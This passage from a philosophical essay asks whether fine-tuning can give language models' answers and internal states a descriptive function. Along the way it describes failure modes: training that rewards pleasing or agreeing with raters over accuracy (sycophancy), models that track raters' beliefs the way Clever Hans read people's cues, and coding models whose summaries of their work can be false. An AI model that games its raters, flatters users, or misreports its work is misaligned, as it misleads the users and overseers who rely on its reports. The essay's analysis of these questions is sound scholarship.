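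A 2023 experiment by Chen, Gan and colleagues, which Williams discusses, did part of this. In two models that had not had RLHF, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, they found directions in the internal states that seemed to encode latitude and longitude. When they pushed the state for a city away from its real coordinates, the models became much worse at naming its country. Pushing the state closer to the real coordinates helped only slightly. This suggests that the models use something like a map. But the researchers counted true answers instead of likely ones, and they did not try the rival edit towards word patterns, so the experiment does not show that the map has the function of matching the Earth.

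Even the full experiment would leave open a third possibility, that the states track what informed writers believe. Just after the capital moved to Kraków, a state that still paired Poland with Warsaw would predict new text better than an updated one. If every reference work shared a mistake, a state with the same mistake would predict those works better than an accurate one. One reply is that informed writers are usually right, and that they write what they do because of what the capital really is. This again raises the problem of how far along the chain of causes to look, which the evidence from pretraining does not settle.

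Writers' beliefs matter less when a text records a process directly, as an automatic weather station's log of hourly temperatures does. A state that tracks the time of day would help a model predict these numbers because the air tends to warm up after sunrise. Such records extend the argument about games to something physical, and they probably provide the strongest case for descriptive functions in a base model. Researchers would still have to show that a model tracks the process, since the model trained on planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly without learning the force that produces them.

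The states may also track something people have no word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it possible that training so unlike human learning produces partly or fully "alien" contents, which divide the world in ways that matter for prediction but do not correspond to human concepts. A state that researchers label "capital of Poland" might match neither the real capital nor any simple pattern of words.

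### Describing the corpus

A base model's outputs might still describe text. Pretraining scores the model's probabilities, never sentences it has written, and the probabilities score best when they match how often writers continue a text in each way. A mismatch raises the loss, and training corrects the probabilities rather than the text, much as the detective corrects the list rather than the shopping. On this view, giving "Canberra" 80% and "Sydney" 20% can accurately describe what people write about Australia without describing Australia itself.

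In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) similarly treats a prompt as a question about the statistics of human language. Someone who asks a base model to complete a sentence about the capital of Australia is in effect asking which words are likely to come next in such text.

Pretraining does not give the probabilities a directive function, because the text is already fixed and they cannot bring any of it about. But when the model generates text, a program uses the same numbers to choose tokens, and they work more like the shopping list. The two uses call for different numbers. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes estimating the distribution of text from predicting a response, and argues that these goals often conflict. The 80/20 split is an ideal estimate of the text but a poor answer to someone who wants to know the capital.

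It is unclear which text the probabilities describe. If they describe only the training corpus, the move to Kraków can never make them wrong, but if they describe what people write in general, "Warsaw" becomes an error once the news changes what people write. Developers prefer models that predict unseen text, which favours the broader reading, but the updates depend only on the training documents.

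A deeper doubt is whether the probabilities describe anything. A piano tuner adjusts a string until it matches a tuning fork, and any mismatch is a fault in the string, but the string doesn't describe the fork. On Millikan's theory, a signal also needs a user that relies on the match, as bees rely on the dance. The model's internal states have such users in its later layers. During pretraining, the final probabilities go only to the program that calculates the loss, which uses them to adjust the model, much as the tuner uses the string's sound to adjust the string.

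A sentence generated from the model's probabilities does not describe the corpus, even if the probabilities do. Likewise, a black ball drawn from an urn of black and white balls is a sample of the contents, not a report that all the balls are black.

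## Whether fine-tuning can confer a descriptive function

Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts text that others have written. Some kinds of fine-tuning score sentences the model writes itself, and a developer can base those scores on whether the sentences are true. Several philosophers think this can give a model's sentences and internal states the function of matching the facts, in which case a false answer would be the model's mistake.

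### The argument from fine-tuning

The argument starts from the same principle as the case against base models:

1. The function of a disposition depends on what selection or learning kept it for.
2. Some fine-tuning strengthens a way of answering because its answers fit the facts.

If both are true, fitting the facts is a function of that way of answering. Anyone who used the principle about selection to argue that base models lack a descriptive function can hardly reject it here, so most of the dispute is about whether real fine-tuning ever works as described.

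Suppose Poland has just moved its capital to Kraków, and a developer fine-tunes a model using raters who have heard the news. Most of the pretraining corpus still favours "Warsaw", but the raters prefer "Kraków", so fine-tuning pushes the model away from the likely continuation and towards the true one. If the capital had not moved, the same raters would have preferred "Warsaw", whereas pretraining on the old corpus would have favoured "Warsaw" in both cases.

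Williams emphasizes that raters in RLHF judge answers by what they mean, which affects what counts as success for the model. If its task is to give appropriate answers, the accuracy of an internal map of capitals can directly explain its success, and researchers who edit the map can measure the effect by counting true answers. But raters also reward qualities other than truth, as in a good limerick, so the argument applies only where they judge an answer by its accuracy.

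Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions this can serve, such as stating facts correctly. In a 2026 summary of their paper, they call the argument from fine-tuning their most straightforward. The argument is that internal states that help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because of the information they carry, so carrying that information becomes their function. The model does not have to be very accurate for this to hold, just as a deer's alarm system has the function of detecting predators even if the deer often bolts at harmless noises.

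They limit the claim to subjects where training emphasized accuracy, but they think rewards for helpfulness also depend on the world, because advice helps only if it works. This extension is weaker because a rater who reads advice about a dripping tap usually doesn't find out whether it fixed the tap.

Butlin and Viebahn say only that models fine-tuned for groundedness or correctness "may" produce outputs with descriptive functions. Their caution is reasonable, partly because an answer can describe something other than what the user cares about. For example, a reward for groundedness plausibly gives answers the function of matching the supplied document, even when the document is out of date.

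### How much fine-tuning changes

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that developers train language models to predict tokens "from start to finish", with human feedback at most determining which completion counts as correct. This describes supervised fine-tuning well, but reinforcement learning has no target wording, so a fluent and likely sentence can still receive no reward. The model still produces only tokens, but that does not rule out a descriptive function. A bee produces only movements, and its dance can have the function of matching the nectar's location.

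Grindrod objects instead that fine-tuning does not explain why language models are so impressive. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3 improved on the best results of earlier fine-tuned models in a range of language tasks. Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether a model has meaningful internal states.

Coelho Mollo and Millière note that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do. A more general reply is that an ability and its function can have different explanations. Evolution gave dogs their sense of smell over millions of years, but if a trainer spends a few months teaching a dog to sit down beside explosives, that training explains why the dog's sitting down indicates explosives. Similarly, a short period of fine-tuning could give a model's answers a new function even if pretraining supplied all the knowledge behind them.

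Grindrod's objection is stronger when applied to internal states. If fine-tuning changes only the readout, pretraining still explains why the underlying states exist. Fine-tuning could give those states a new function only by keeping them, meaning that it would have changed them if they had led to false answers. In Laubrock's experiments, one model improved largely through a changed representation of the statement and another through later processing, so the answer may differ between models.

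### Raters who share a false belief

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, accepts that fine-tuning changes what a model represents. But it argues that fine-tuning moves the model towards representing human beliefs, as people express them in text and in ratings of answers, rather than the world itself.

Suppose all the raters believe the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. They would reward answers that repeat it over answers that deny it. They would give the same ratings if the wall were visible, so on this question training selects for agreement with the raters.

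The problem also affects questions that the raters get right. Suppose they are right about 970 questions out of 1,000. A model that always gives the true answer earns the reward 970 times, while a model that always says what the raters believe earns it 1,000 times. Training cannot distinguish the two ways of answering on the 970 questions, and on the other 30 it favours saying what the raters believe. Shea's account of the frog supports this conclusion, because the reward corresponds to the food, and a falsehood that the raters believe earns it as reliably as a truth they believe.

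The explosives dog suggests a reply. The trainer gives it a treat for sitting beside the boxes that the trainer believes contain explosives. If the trainer is wrong about three boxes in a hundred, the dog will still learn to detect explosives, and few people would say that it detects the trainer's beliefs. But this is because the dog can't tell which boxes the trainer is wrong about. If it could read the trainer's face, as Clever Hans read people's cues, it might learn to respond to the trainer's expression instead of to explosives.

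Like Clever Hans, the horse that answered questions by reading people's cues, a language model can often respond to what its raters believe, because its corpus contains a great deal of evidence about common misconceptions. It can probably predict that a rater will accept a popular myth. It is much less likely to predict a rater's mistake about the population of a small town, especially if different raters make different mistakes. Its best way to get the reward is then to use what it learned about the town in pre-training. The objection that fine-tuning rewards agreement with raters rather than accuracy is therefore strong for widespread misconceptions and weaker for scattered errors.

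Developers can weaken it further by having raters look up the answers and by correcting ratings that turn out to be wrong. If someone discovers the mistake about the Great Wall and reverses the scores, later updates will favour the truth, but this won't happen while everyone involved believes the myth.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that a system can have abilities relevant to the world, including understanding, without internal states directed at the world. If so, a model whose states track only human beliefs might still understand a lot about the Great Wall.

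### A borrowed connection to the world

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that a fine-tuned model gets its connection to the world from its raters. On this view, the theory that functions come from selection became credible by explaining animals without language, whose mistakes lose them food or get them killed. Fine-tuning instead selects for adequate language, and the raters connect that language to things. Cojocariu contrasts this with a child learning the word "cat", who has already met cats, so that the word attaches to a connection those meetings created.

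Relying on a trainer's knowledge does not by itself rule out a descriptive function. A dog trained to detect explosives depends on the trainer's knowledge for its reward, and the explosives mean nothing to it, yet its behaviour comes to indicate them. But unlike a model trained only on text, the dog has direct contact with the explosives because it smells them. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think such contact is necessary, because people also learn about many things only from others.

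Training for some newer systems depends less on what people believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception and action with success. If a robot is scored on whether it picks up a cup, a wrong estimate of the cup's position lowers the score regardless of what anyone believes about the cup.

Cojocariu would probably not be satisfied, because the paper's main claim is that only organisms have a real connection to the world, which they gain through experience. A cat stalking a mouse, for example, has this connection without any words. If this is right, no fine-tuning could give a language model that connection. This objection is more a reason to reject the whole theory of function behind the argument than to doubt fine-tuning in particular.

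### Proofs and programs that have to run

A proof checker is a program that rejects a formal proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. It replaces the human raters, so nobody's opinion of the theorem affects the reward. Training with such a checker therefore selects for valid proofs more clearly than training with human raters selects for truth.

Rewarding a model for proofs that pass a formal checker gives those proofs the function of matching what follows from the stated assumptions, but it gives no descriptive function to the model's English reports about them. Suppose someone wants a theorem about all whole numbers from 2 upwards but types "greater than 2" into the formal statement. The model may prove the typed statement correctly and then report, in English, that it has proved the result for 2 as well. The checker examines only the formal proof, so the training does nothing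 to make the report accurate.

A program is a set of instructions to a computer, so it resembles the shopper's list more than the detective's. A reward for passing test cases gives the program a directive function, which is to make the computer produce certain outputs. For example, a program that sorts a list of names makes the computer put them in order without describing them.

The internal states that help the model write the program can still have descriptive functions. Suppose the program has to count the days between two dates. A model that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year will fail some of the tests, so training favours an internal state that matches the calendar. This is the same kind of argument as for Othello-GPT, except that the reward now depends on what happens when a computer runs the model's output.

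A coding model usually also writes a sentence or two about its work, such as "The function now handles leap years correctly". If the reward depends only on test results, the model gets the same reward whether its summary is true or false. A developer who wants the summary to have a descriptive function has to score the summary too.

### Two models with the same answers

A developer could fine-tune two copies of a base model, rewarding one for true answers and the other for short answers. If, by coincidence, the true answers in every batch the copies produced during training were exactly the short ones, the two copies would receive the same updates and end up with identical parameters.

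On the selected-effects account, only the copy rewarded for truth has the function of answering truly. Its training would have strengthened a true answer even if that answer had been long, while the other copy's training would have weakened it. The case has the same structure as Sober's toy.

Many people will find it hard to accept that identical models can differ in this way, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept it even in a more extreme case. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully trained one. It would give the same answers, but they think its internal states would represent nothing, because no history of selection determines which answers count as successes. They add that even brief further training could start to give it functions.

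The case is a variation on the philosophers' "swampman", an exact duplicate of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. People who think a thing's function depends on its history usually accept that the swampman's organs have no functions at first. They can point out that history matters elsewhere too, since even a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery.

This is less satisfying for someone who has to use or repair the models. No test of the two copies could reveal which was rewarded for truth, and both would make the same errors on new questions. Their histories would matter in practice only if training continued with the same rewards and a long true answer appeared. Such a complete coincidence is very unlikely in real training, so different rewards normally produce different models.

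### Which training selects for accuracy

Developers can also reward several things at once. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being correct and up to half a point for a friendly tone. A false answer would lose a point, and a curt one would lose up to half a point, so training selects for both accuracy and friendliness. Having two functions is not a problem in itself, since on Millikan's view the bee's dance both describes and directs.

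The mixture is harder to interpret when one approval score rewards both accuracy and charm. Training then selects for accuracy where raters can easily spot errors, and for pleasing or convincing them where they can't, as the studies of sycophancy showed. A single model could therefore have a descriptive function when it answers arithmetic questions but not when it assesses a user's business plan.

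Applying the counterfactual test to each kind of training gives these results:

| Kind of training | What it selects for | What could acquire a descriptive function |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples | Matching the example text | No answers, on the strength of the updates alone |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, filtered by a check | Passing the check | Answers, about whatever the check tests |
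| Approval from raters who rely on what they already believe | Agreeing with the raters and pleasing them | Answers, where the model can't anticipate the raters' errors |
| Approval from raters who look up the facts | Fitting the facts they look up, along with pleasing them | Answers, about those facts |
| Reward for groundedness | Fitting the supplied document | Answers, about the document |
| Reward from a proof checker | Valid steps | Proofs, about what follows from the assumptions |
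| Reward from test cases for code | Producing the expected outputs | Internal states, but not the program itself |

In the TruthRL experiment, which used a reward that allowed for "I don't know", training strengthened this answer on questions the model got wrong more often than right. "I don't know" could therefore acquire the unusual function of matching a fact about the model itself, that it is likely to be wrong.

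### Describing without asserting

A car's fuel gauge has a descriptive function. If it shows a full tank when the tank is empty, the error is in the gauge. But the gauge does not assert that the tank is full, so assertion must require more than a descriptive function.

Butlin and Viebahn argue that even a language model whose answers have descriptive functions does not make assertions, because the people who talk to it can't sanction it. They regard assertion as a social practice governed by norms. A neighbour who tells you that the pharmacy is open takes some responsibility for that being true. If it is closed, you can complain, ask for an explanation or stop trusting the neighbour, and people who care about such consequences have a reason to be careful.

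Users can penalize a chatbot by giving an answer a thumbs-down, and a developer may use these ratings in later training, which can make similar answers less common. This seems more like recalibrating a gauge than holding someone responsible. A complaint during a conversation may produce an apology, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. It would be harder to say whether a system could be held responsible if it remembered its users' complaints and lost something it valued when they stopped trusting it.

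Butlin and Viebahn also discuss proxy assertions, which people make by means of an AI system. If an airline's chatbot tells a customer that a ticket is refundable, the customer can hold the airline to it, so the airline is the one making the assertion. This account works well when an organization takes responsibility for the answers. It is less clear who, if anyone, is asserting something when a user asks a general-purpose chatbot about the Great Wall and the developer has warned that answers may be wrong.

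Williams and Bayne think there are weighty considerations both for and against counting chatbots as asserters. They propose that chatbots are "proto-assertors", which do something close to asserting. Similarly, a toddler who announces that it is raining makes a remark about the weather that can be wrong, but adults don't hold the toddler responsible for it as they would another adult. The comparison is imperfect because toddlers usually grow into full asserters, while a chatbot may acquire an adult's vocabulary without becoming any more accountable.

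A descriptive function therefore depends on training, while assertion depends on someone taking responsibility for what is said. Changing the reward might give a model's answers the function of being true, but it would not make the model answerable to anyone. Conversely, an organization could take responsibility for a chatbot's answers without changing how the developer trained it.

### Treating chatbot talk as make-believe

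Some philosophers explain what chatbots' sentences mean, or why people can learn from them, without appealing to training functions. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that the sentences are literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of make-believe. Mallory starts from the point that many theories of meaning impose at least one of three requirements on speakers: the right causal or social links to the things spoken of, an intention to communicate, and the ability to follow conventions, which on one view requires the option of doing otherwise. Mallory thinks current chatbots fail these requirements.

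Nevertheless, someone who asks a digital assistant for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory explains this with the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience will imagine a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew the banana intended. The banana is a prop, an object whose real features determine what people are supposed to imagine. A chatbot's text can also be a prop, prompting the user to imagine someone stating a fact.

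People can use such games to learn about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and finds out where Crotone is. Mallory compares learning from chatbots with learning from scientific instruments. Mallory's account also doesn't imply that everyone who talks to a machine is deluded. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed when a secretary who knew it was only a program asked for privacy while using it. Mallory thinks the secretary was playing make-believe, but accepts that some users are deluded.

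Fictionalism still needs to explain why the game is informative. Describing Italy as a boot is informative because Italy is shaped like one. A chatbot's answer about Burkina Faso is informative because training produced a system whose text usually fits the facts. On Mallory's view, then, the history of training still matters as a reason to trust the prop, but it isn't the source of the prop's meaning. Mallory also separates what a chatbot's text means from whether the network has internal representations, so one could accept the make-believe account and still think that fine-tuning gives some internal states descriptive functions.

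Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also uses the idea of fiction, but treats language models the way philosophers treat scientific models. On this view, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have constructed, and people mostly use it to generate fictitious members of that class. Fine-tuning would then change which texts count as appropriate. A model trained to answer like an expert would represent the sort of thing an expert might write, and each answer would be an invented example.

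### Ordinary meaning and everyday use

Grindrod, by contrast, thinks a chatbot's sentences have the ordinary meanings that their words have in a public language. One difficulty is that many words have several meanings. When a person says "bank", the speaker's intention seems to determine whether the word refers to a riverside or a financial institution. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* gives the example of Sita, who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She interprets the question, considers the possible routes, forms beliefs about them and answers because she wants to answer sincerely. The paper argues that a language model has no beliefs about what the words mean and no such intention.

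Grindrod replies that people may need intentions to establish a convention without needing them every time they follow it. There are also other ways to settle ambiguity. According to one proposal Grindrod cites, what happens later in a conversation can help determine what an earlier word referred to. For example, if a chatbot recommends a bank and goes on to discuss interest rates, "bank" referred to a financial institution.

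On this view, a false sentence is false no matter who or what produces it, so fine-tuning matters only to whether producing it is a failure by the model.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) answers that question without using training history. It proposes that AI systems have "deployment functions", which come from what people design, deploy or use them to do. If a company offers a chatbot for answering factual questions, answering them is the chatbot's function, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. An internal component's function is whatever it contributes to that purpose.

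One objection is that developers usually don't know what the components do, so they can't have intended them to have any particular function. The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals help it do so. Similarly, an internal state that tracks capitals could have a descriptive function because it helps a chatbot answer questions about them.

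Unlike Cummins's account of function, this one easily allows for malfunction, because the system is supposed to do what people use it for. It also gives the two identical models the same function if people use both to answer questions. The paper argues that this account suits researchers who study how a model works internally, since they mostly want to know why the model succeeds or fails at its current job.

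The disadvantage is that functions then change with use. A novelist might use a chatbot to write a character's lies while a student uses the same chatbot to study geography, and the same internal state could have a descriptive function only in the student's conversation. Functions that depend on users' purposes also can't explain how a model could represent anything independently of people, which is what Coelho Mollo and Millière set out to show.

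The two accounts also disagree about flattery. Suppose training rewarded a chatbot for agreeing with users, and the company then sells it as a source of reliable information. When the chatbot confirms a customer's mistaken opinion, a historical account can count the answer as a success, because training selected for agreement. The deployment account counts it as a malfunction, because the company deployed the chatbot to give reliable information.
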